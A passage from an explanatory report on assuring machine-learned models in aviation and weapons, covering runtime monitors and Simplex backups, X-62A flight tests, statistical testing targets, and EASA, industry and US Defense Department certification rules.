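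Bloomfield and Rushby quantify how much understanding a design adds to test evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has, with no other evidence, only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. If engineers have also examined the design and are 95% confident that it has no faults, they can expect another 10,000 failure-free hours after the same test. With the same confidence, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for a new aircraft type to enter service if it will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, and the first year's record then supports the second. Engineers don't start with that 95% confidence in a learned model, so the same test hours justify expecting far fewer hours without a failure.

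Other researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this work but do not think it amounts to assurance. They are probably too pessimistic about small collision-avoidance networks such as those for ACAS Xu, where a proof can partly replace understanding the network. Their view is more convincing for large networks that interpret camera images.

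### How a backup takes over

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A safety system that the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, leveled the wings and pulled up.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. The safety system did not need to diagnose the pilot, because it would have pulled the aircraft up whatever the reason for the dive. It could do the same if a learned model were flying.

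A common design is the Simplex architecture, which works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steep descent.
2. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the model's output during operation and can override it, works out whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command.
3. If it could, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it could not, a simple backup controller takes over and flies a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as levelling the wings and climbing.

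*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do everything the learned controller does. A backup that can only level off and climb is no use in a dogfight, but it is much easier to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby cite guidelines for uncrewed aircraft from the standards body ASTM, F3269-17, as endorsing this kind of design.

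Simplex suits systems that change often. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purposes included testing new controllers and updating control software on a running system. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the monitor does not rely on assumptions about how the main controller works, so engineers need not reverify safety each time they change that controller. A retrained model may still contain regressions, but the monitor should block any that would break the rules it enforces. If the monitor has a fault, engineers can look for it in code that people wrote.

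Engineers can use the same checks to catch a bad update before anyone is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. Engineers can count how often it comes closer, even when nobody is in danger. If the count rises after an update, the update may have caused a regression.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. The monitor enforces only the rules engineers gave it, and switching to the backup may mean abandoning the aircraft's task.

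### Choosing the moment to switch

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller could prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed.

Suppose an aircraft must never go below 500 feet. It is descending at *v* feet per second, the backup takes *t* seconds to respond, and it then slows the descent by *a* feet per second every second. Before it levels off, the aircraft will lose

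*vt* + *v*²/2*a*

feet. With a response time of one second and a pull-up of 32 feet per second every second, the backup has to take over at these altitudes:

| Rate of descent (feet per second) | Altitude lost (feet) | Lowest safe altitude for switching (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 526 |
| 100 | 256 | 756 |
| 200 | 825 | 1,325 |

Engineers also need to allow for errors. If the altimeter can read 50 feet too high, they should add 50 feet to each altitude in the last column. If the real aircraft pulls up more slowly than their equations predict, the guarantee may not hold.

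The monitor would be simpler if it always switched at 1,325 feet, which is safe at all three speeds. But the backup would then needlessly interrupt a model flying level at 1,000 feet. A monitor that calculates the switching point during flight causes fewer of these interruptions, but it has to finish the calculation in time.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a system of this kind on a modified F-16. The software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started at that moment. As the safety margin shrinks, it gives less weight to the pilot's commands and more to the backup's. In 14 tests over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot tried to break them.

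A human piloted these flights, although the researchers also intend the system for AI. Fourteen successes alone would be weak evidence, since a system that failed 19% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 14 flights. The case for the system depends more on the mathematics behind it.

False alarms can easily outnumber real ones. If a model gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in ten hours, there will be 100 false alarms for every real one. Some false alarms will create danger, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often produces false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

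In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a driverless car correctly identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Its emergency backup cannot identify objects, so it slams on the brakes. To prevent this, engineers have to design the main system to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the backup.

Engineers can reduce unnecessary takeovers by proving that the backup can recover from a wider range of situations. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) switches between several backup controllers, which gives the learned controller more freedom to act. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the backup to be a neural network, as long as the system checks it while running.

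Designers also have to decide what happens after the backup takes over. In the traditional design, it stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that returns control to the neural network once it is safe to do so, and retrains the network after it proposes a potentially unsafe command. The retraining could make other decisions worse, but the monitor remains in place to catch dangerous ones.

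### How often will both fail?

Suppose a learned controller gives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. An unsafe command will then get through once per million hours (1,000 × 1,000). This holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that whatever caused the unsafe command does not also make the monitor more likely to miss it.

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe commands happen because the altimeter reads too high. The monitor uses the same altimeter, so it misses all of these. A dangerous command now gets through about once per 20,000 hours, 50 times as often as the first calculation suggested. Over a million hours, the failures look like this:

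| Cause | Unsafe commands | Missed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter reads too high | 50 | 50 |
| Anything else | 950 | About 1 |

Retraining the model to eliminate the other 950 errors would prevent only about one dangerous command. Giving the monitor a separate altimeter would prevent nearly all of the other 50 dangerous commands, unless both altimeters failed together. Engineers therefore need to know which causes of error the model and the monitor share.

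It is very hard to show that the monitor fails independently of the model. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's own unsafe commands, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 such commands without a miss. If the model issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, that would take three million hours. Engineers could test the monitor with artificial unsafe commands instead, but these tests would leave out whatever makes the real model go wrong.

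Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to confirm that systems fail independently to the degree critical systems need, and no strong reason to expect it. Even two systems with different sensors and training data may fail together because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless taxi. Such an accident was unlikely to have been in anyone's test set.

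### Learned agents in a fighter jet

The best-known flight tests of a safeguard around learned models used the X-62A, the modified two-seat F-16 that Singletary and colleagues also used. Learned models began flying it in simulated air combat in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that one project, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, made 21 test flights by September 2023.

The aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one of them, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft to run learned models. The chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots"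 but said that each test was no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

Engineers could therefore change the agents quickly. After the first flights, DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported some differences from the simulations but no major problems. An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said his team could update an agent using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours, and he gave much of the credit to the safety trips.

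Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the DARPA project changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over its 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The line count does not measure how often engineers retrained a network. By the end, the AI agents were flying mock dogfights against human pilots, as close as 2,000 feet apart. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during these dogfights.

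Lockheed Martin says it has since tested a missile-evading agent on the aircraft at more than 100 test points and installed updates within hours, according to The Aviationist (2026). The outlet adds that it is unclear whether the engineers did many rounds of training and flying or only one.

These tests show that a safeguard can let engineers try changes without verifying the whole system again. They do not show that the changes were correct, because the safety trips protect the aircraft whether or not an update works. The trips also do not check whether an agent has chosen the right target. They hand control to a person in the cockpit, so an uncrewed aircraft would need a backup that can keep flying by itself. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the Air Force tested stricter rules to keep an agent within limits set by its users.

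The safeguard does not require the agent to be repeatable either. Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that a learned model might respond in two completely different ways to the same request. This would make an error harder to reproduce, but the safety trips would work the same way because they respond to what the aircraft is doing.

### Storing the network's mistakes

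Christensen and colleagues use a different kind of safeguard, called a safety net, for networks that imitate a table of collision-avoidance advice. They built one for a simplified system that advises turns and another for a system that advises climbs and descents:

1. They trained small networks to imitate the table.
2. They ran the networks on every point in the table and compared the answers.
3. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the right answer in a separate list.
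4. In flight, the software would round the situation to the nearest point and look for it in the list. If the point is there, the software uses the stored answer. If not, it uses the network's.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network's answer is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the list of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

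(One MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

This lets engineers correct an error almost as they would in written software. They add one entry to the list, without changing any other answer or needing to know why the network was wrong. But this works only if the network's answers are repeatable. If the aircraft's computer rounds differently from the one that checked the network, the network could give a new wrong answer that is not in the list.

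The guarantee also covers only the points in the table. The system for turns uses 41 bearings to the other aircraft. If evenly spaced, these are 9 degrees apart, so the software may place the other aircraft up to 4.5 degrees from its true bearing. The original method blends the values of neighbouring points instead of rounding to the nearest one.

At this size, the networks don't save memory. A plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues think they could shrink the larger safety net to about 20 MiB with a more compact format.

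The full system would benefit more from compression, but it would also produce many more errors to store. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full system for turns would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in the simplified version. If 40 networks of that size were wrong as often as the small ones, they would need about 170 million corrections. At 13 bytes each, these would fill more than 2 gigabytes, far more than a flight management computer can hold.

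Safety nets also work only where engineers already know the right answer for every case, which rules out most camera images.

### Restricting where and when the model operates

The quickest safeguard is often to stop using a model in the conditions where it fails. On the day one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo began keeping its cars off certain roads when flooding was likely.

Engineers can choose a restriction without knowing why the model fails, as long as they know a condition that predicts the failure. In the earlier example of the noisy radar, people could take over the labelling near its airfield without knowing about the noise. But if someone moved the radar to another airfield, the failures would start again there.

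A narrower operational design domain also leaves engineers with fewer hazards to consider. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that driving on a freeway or in a traffic jam is easier than driving in a city. However, the system has to detect when it has left its permitted conditions, and engineers need evidence that it does so reliably. A navigation system can detect whether an aircraft is inside a permitted area, but detecting that the road ahead is about to flood is much harder.

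Restrictions can also remove much of the system's value. If all the failures occur in 1% of encounters, people may be able to handle those encounters themselves. But an air-defence unit cannot choose where aircraft will come from, and it may not have enough people or time to take over from the model.

### When the safeguard also has to interpret the scene

A monitor cannot protect a pedestrian it has no information about. If the model that interprets the camera images misses a pedestrian, and the monitor relies on that model's list of objects, the monitor will approve a path that hits the pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is a serious problem for their approach.

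They illustrate this with a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept changing the classification until just over a second before the impact, when it settled on a bicycle.

A simpler monitor might have avoided this by treating anything in the car's way as an obstacle, without trying to identify it. A car braking firmly from 40 miles per hour can stop in about three seconds. But this monitor would also brake for the cardboard box. Monitors simple enough to verify tend to react crudely, and making them react more sensibly requires giving them learned models of their own.

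Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several layers, as nuclear power stations do. One system runs the reactor, another keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. In a car, a learned safety system could change lanes early to avoid an unidentified object, so the crude emergency brake would rarely have to act. Engineers could also give the car different simple backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in traffic and cameras with speed control on a highway.

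Engineers can sometimes change the task so that a simple safeguard is enough. A driverless shuttle on its own enclosed track does not have to recognise pedestrians. An air-defence system could refuse to fire at any aircraft that sends the correct coded radio reply. This check requires no learned model, but it would not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter.

The layers make dangerous failures rarer, but the strong guarantee comes from the simple backup at the end and covers only the dangers that backup can detect. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. They also would not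 have kept a Waymo car from passing a stopped school bus if nobody was directly in front of the car. A safeguard against that would have to recognise the bus's flashing lights, which Waymo's software sometimes could not do with confidence.

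## What do aviation authorities require?

As of December 2026, aviation authorities appear not to have adopted binding rules written for learned models. Draft rules and standards would let makers install models with frozen weights, but not for the most critical functions. Makers would have to show that the training data is suitable and that the model performs well enough, instead of linking every requirement to lines of code. EASA also wants explanations, but accepts that engineers will not always be able to provide them.

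### Where DO-178C stops fitting

DO-178C relies on links in both directions between requirements and code. Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that code that isn't linked to a requirement counts as a problem even if it works correctly.

A neural network that recognises "No Entry" signs at an airport might be required to detect the sign in at least 90% of images. Whether it does depends on all its weights together, so no individual weight can be matched to a requirement. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing an industry standard for learned models, lists this among the gaps in current certification.

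Zietsman also quotes CoDANN II, a study by EASA and Daedalean on how to assure neural networks in aviation. CoDANN II describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman takes this partly to mean that the same input can give different outputs. That can be true of a language model, but not of a sign detector with frozen weights and fixed arithmetic.

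The remark makes more sense as a point about evidence. An engineer can read the code for the landing-gear warning and see that the warning will sound whenever the gear is up below 500 feet. With the sign detector, the engineer has to measure its accuracy on a sample of images and infer its accuracy on others.

Engineers can still trace much of the work before and after training. If the system must work at night, they can link that requirement to night-time images in the training and test data. After training, they can trace how a compiler turns the network into instructions for the aircraft's computer. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues wrote their own compiler partly because the existing one for their chip transformed networks in so many ways that the changes were hard to trace.

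### What would replace it

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, builds on the CoDANN work. The levels describe how much authority a system has. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decisions. Level 2 systems can act by themselves, but a person watches and can override them. Level 3 systems, which the paper leaves for later, have full authority, and a person watches them from a distance or not at all.

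The paper's main proposal is "learning assurance". Engineers have to show that they have found and corrected enough errors in the learning process, such as wrong labels or missing data, that the model meets its requirements, works on new inputs and is robust. A model that passes may still give some wrong answers.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's process is W-shaped because engineers verify the model twice:

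1. They write the requirements and define the operational design domain.
2. They collect and label data, and check that it represents those conditions.
3. They train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on data they kept back.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. They verify the converted version and check it against the original requirements.

The second round is needed because rounding on the aircraft's computer can change the outputs. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a research project that looked for practical ways to do the harder parts, such as checking that data is representative and that a model will perform well on inputs it wasn't trained on.

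For now, EASA will not accept learned models at levels A and B, the two most critical levels for aircraft software, because nobody has settled how makers could meet some of the most challenging objectives at those levels. Models that learn from unlabelled data may go no higher than level D. Designers can normally give a component a lower level if an independent component backs it up, but EASA does not allow this for parts inside a learned component. For example, designers could not combine two level C models in one component to do a level B job.

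The concept paper is not binding, but such papers can affect individual products. EASA's *AI Roadmap 2.0* reports that the agency was already applying the first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with unusual features.

EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for level 1 and 2 AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, to fit the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to comments on the first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

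The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing the industry standard together, so it has two names, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. They set up their committee in 2019. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Like EASA, SAE International and EUROCAE limit learned models on aircraft to level C and below. Their draft would allow learned models in air traffic control software at one level higher than EASA initially accepts.

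The FAA's 2024 roadmap is a plan and sets no requirements. It favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards where possible, so the FAA's eventual requirements may depend heavily on ED-324/ARP6983.

| Document | What it is | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance for levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed European specifications | Comments closed March 2026, responses pending in September |
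| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | Guidance extended to level 3 | Draft published June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard | Draft, due by 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Plan for future policy | Published 2024 |

### Who needs an explanation, and of what?

EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have. It distinguishes the explanations that pilots and controllers need during a flight from those that engineers, certifiers, maintenance staff and accident investigators need before or after it.

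Pilots need timely information that helps them understand what the system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. The other group needs far more detail about the model's inner workings. For this group, EASA links explanation to repair unusually directly. It wants explanations to help these people establish how inputs cause outputs, find the conditions in which the model performs badly, and find the model's limits to "help in its fixing".

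But EASA's framework also covers the risk that remains when engineers cannot explain a model well enough to meet all the objectives. They would then have to limit the harm an error could do, for instance with a runtime monitor. A maker who cannot say why a model fails may therefore still be able to satisfy EASA, if the model's job is not too critical. In a paper for aviation regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

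The draft industry standard is less useful to pilots because its first issue leaves out human factors. A separate group within the committee is working on them.

EASA also wants systems to record data for safety monitoring in service and for investigations. An ordinary video recording may not be enough to reproduce an error. If the recorder compresses the images, the pixels will differ slightly from the ones the model processed, and an error that depended on the original pixels may not recur in the replay.

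The draft industry standard requires makers to freeze the model's weights. This gives them much of the repeatability they need, but they still have to control rounding on the aircraft's computer.

### A network that can miss one image in ten

Aviation safety targets apply to whole systems, so engineers have to work out how accurate a model inside the system needs to be. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a camera system that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if the aircraft approaches a restricted area.

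At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, a pilot who takes three seconds to react and then brakes as hard as possible will travel about 66 metres. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves it little more than a second.

The calculation goes like this:

1. A missing warning counts as a minor failure, because the pilots should see the sign anyway. Minor failures may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours.
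2. After sharing out this allowance among the parts of the system, Pai lets the sign detector miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.
3. The detector looks at 12 images in a row and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.
4. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ for *i* from 7 to 12. C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12.
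5. This reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires *p* to be no more than 0.1.

A network that is wrong on one image in ten can therefore meet the target. At that error rate, the detector would miss about one sign in 20,000, a quarter of the rate the target allows.

Engineers also need enough test images to be confident about *p*. Pai uses the formula

*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / 2*ε*²

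Here *ε* is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true rates, and *δ* is the chance of a larger gap. With *ε* = 0.012, which is half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and *δ* = 0.001, the engineers need 26,393 independent images. Halving *ε* would quadruple that number.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network would miss a sign in either all 12 images or none, so it would miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

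Pai acknowledges that images in a sequence are not independent and uses the calculation only to set the requirements. Engineers would have to test the finished system on realistic sequences. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 2 signs in 10,000, they would have to test it on about 15,000 encounters with signs without a single miss. Pai also leaves false alarms for future work, so the requirements are incomplete.

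Even so, the example shows how much the evidence would change. DO-178C relies by design on careful software development rather than failure rates, but Pai expects authorities to require both for learned components. Engineers can meet these requirements without explaining individual errors, although knowing that glare caused most of the misses would let them concentrate their tests on sunny days.

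### Does a retrained model need approval again?

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that either qualifies for use or does not. On that view, a model with new weights is a new version of the software, and the old approval does not automatically cover it.

Like conventional flight software, a model can qualify with "open problem reports", which record known faults that the makers have not yet corrected. Authorities require the makers to be able to justify leaving each fault in place.

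It is less clear how much evidence makers must produce again after retraining. Military Aerospace reports that researchers are still developing methods to answer such questions. DO-330, the aviation standard for tools used to write or check software, could serve as a model. Zietsman explains that a tool keeps its qualification if nothing changes. If only the tool's environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. If the tool itself changes, engineers analyse the impact to decide which evidence is still valid and which they must renew.

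This works less well for a learned model, because changing the weights can affect any decision. After retraining the sign detector, engineers could probably keep the requirements, the safety targets, the evidence about the computer and compiler, and their checks on unchanged data. They would have to repeat the tests of both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer.

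Whether they could reuse the 26,393 test images depends on how they made the new version. Suppose they prepared ten versions before testing any of them. To be equally confident about all ten, they would replace 2/*δ* in Pai's formula with 20/*δ*, which raises the number of images needed to only about 34,400. But if they retrained the old version to correct its errors on the test images, the new version's score on those images would be too high, so they would need new ones.

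Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assessed software that identifies military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*. The system was low-criticality (level D) and used a frozen network. They proposed that significant updates should go through documentation, review and possibly recertification.

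When they tried out their approach, they found that the system was encountering vehicles and conditions that its training data did not represent, which gave the engineers reason to retrain the model. They also found that the project had no structured way to update the model after certification and no procedure for getting a new version approved.

Sridhar and colleagues combine the results of manual reviews and automated checks into a weighted score out of 100. A score of 80 to 90 means "strong assurance", and anything below 60 is insufficient. The score covers four processes, including managing versions and updates, and could hide a serious weakness in one of them. If all four had equal weight, a system that scored 40 on managing versions and updates but 95 on the other three would score 81 overall, enough for "strong assurance". It would be safer to set a minimum for each process as well.

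Models that learn in flight are harder to certify because all the evidence about a model applies to one set of weights. If the weights changed during a flight, the tests would no longer apply to the model on the aircraft. The draft industry standard excludes these models, and the FAA's roadmap treats them separately from frozen models.

EASA's draft third concept paper covers reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Engineers can train the model in a simulator rather than in flight, then freeze it and test it like any other.

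Authorities still want makers to watch for signs that a frozen model needs to change. EASA suggests that regulators ask how makers will detect declining performance, unexpected behaviour, and changes in the data a model receives. In the surveillance system, that kind of monitoring revealed the unfamiliar vehicles.

### Could a learned model do the most critical jobs?

Some engineers think existing methods can accommodate frozen models with a few additions. SAE International and EUROCAE say their standard fills a gap without disrupting the other standards for aircraft systems. Pai, whose work has contributed to their committee's, argues that a frozen network is deterministic and that its errors are systematic, like those in ordinary software.

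Others think learned models are fundamentally different. The committee's own description on the website of EUROCAE, its host, says that AI has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other flight software. Pai is right about frozen networks, but they may still be unsuitable for the most critical jobs, where the main difficulty is showing that errors are rare enough.

For large airliners, the usual limits on failures are:

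| Level | Effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Does EASA accept learned models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes, if trained on labelled data |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Not yet |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Not yet |

A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could complete the level C tests in a year. The level B tests would need 10,000 aircraft to finish in the same time. This supports EASA's decision to stop at level C, although EASA does not give it as its reason.

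Nobody should rely on a calculation like Pai's to solve this problem, because fog or a dirty lens could spoil all 12 images at once. If the images were independent, a network that missed 2% of them would miss fewer than one sign in a billion. To justify even a much weaker claim, engineers would need to know what makes the network miss signs and whether the same cause affects every image in a sequence. An explanation of the errors would therefore matter more at levels A and B than at level D, where testing can provide most of the evidence.

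Small networks such as those for ACAS Xu may be an exception, because proofs about their behaviour could replace some of the flight hours.

EASA plans to reconsider its limits as it gains experience with learned models. That experience will have to come from less critical systems at first, and a clean record on those systems may not show that a model is safe enough for more critical ones. A model that had flown for 300,000 hours without a failure would have met the testing target for level C, but only 1% of the target for level B.

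## What do armed forces require, and do they need explanations?

The US, the UK and NATO all want people to understand the AI their forces use, but published US policy does not require anyone to explain an error before correcting it. The policy is much more specific about retesting a weapon after a change and being able to change it quickly. Explanations are most useful to the engineers who make the changes and less useful to operators during combat.

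Armed forces generally approve their own weapons, whereas aircraft makers have to satisfy an outside authority. A defence ministry can also waive or rewrite its own orders, but not a law.

### What the US directive requires

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

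The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, contains little about explanation. Designers have to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that fits the harm a mistake could do. People have to be able to explain the technology, but the weapon doesn't have to produce explanations itself. The department does not define "explainable", so an engineer who can describe a model's training data, test results and known limits might comply without being able to explain why the model got a particular image wrong.

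Operators must be able to see what the system is doing, what they have to do themselves, and how to switch functions on and off. An air-defence display could meet this requirement by showing that the system is about to fire and how to stop it, without explaining why the system labelled the target "hostile".

The directive also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with five principles that the department adopted in 2020: it must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" comes closest to explainability. It means that staff have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and its development, with auditable methods, data sources and documents. The directive makes these principles mandatory, but a word like "appropriate" is hard to enforce.

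### Testing again after a change

The rules about changes are more concrete:

- Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time.
- Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system using new data.
- After the first round of operational tests, any further change needs appropriate testing to check that it has not degraded critical safety features.
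- If new algorithms take an autonomous weapon outside what senior officials approved, they must approve it again, once before development and once before it enters service.

These rules cover changing the system and looking for regressions, but they do not explicitly require engineers to find the cause of a failure or prove that it cannot recur.

The last rule is hard to apply to a learned model because it depends on whether the algorithms differ "substantially" from the approved ones. Retraining can change every weight in a network and hardly affect its decisions, or change a few weights and affect many decisions. Officials would need to compare how the two versions behave, and the directive does not set a threshold for a substantial difference.

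Many air-defence systems don't need senior approval. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft. The testing rules still apply to these weapons. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews, but that clause does not cover the testing rules.

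The department also accepts that some failures will happen. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out missions, not as eliminating risk by never firing. Accepting some failures conflicts with the idea that a dangerous failure must never happen again.

The directive binds only the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The organisation wants the department to limit waivers and be open about its reviews, and wants the US to pass a law on autonomous weapons.

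### The push for speed in 2026

US policy in 2026 put more weight on getting AI into service quickly. A strategy the department released in January requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). The department's own directives are not laws, so the board could in principle waive some of the retesting rules.

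On 5 June, a presidential memorandum called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also named assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither made any office responsible for assurance nor funded it. They argue that rushed testing can backfire, because operators learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody knows how it fails. They are mainly concerned with generative models, such as chatbots, which companies update constantly. Testers have more time with a frozen image classifier in a missile.

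The memorandum also instructed the department to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. That deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it, so the directive's 2023 text may no longer be current.

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services cannot repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November, so these details may have changed (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected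 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The rule makes sense for an unchanged system. But after engineers retrain a model, they may not know whether they have created a new risk until they test it. They could treat the change as material if the old and new versions disagree on more than a few recordings.

Another new department rule, in force since 8 September, could help investigators. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software teams using AI tools must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to write or test the software. A person must also approve any change an AI tool makes to safety-critical functions. The rule is about code that AI tools write, but an engineer needs the same kind of record to reproduce a learned model's failure.

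### NATO, the UK, the Red Cross and the UN

NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists explainability and traceability as one of its six principles of responsible use. Members commit to making AI appropriately understandable and transparent, and to checking it through national or NATO procedures. The commitment is political, and each country decides how to put it into practice.

The UK's JSP 936, published in 2024, is an internal order like the US directive. It sets out how defence staff should apply the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles for AI. Under one of these principles, the relevant people must appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so.

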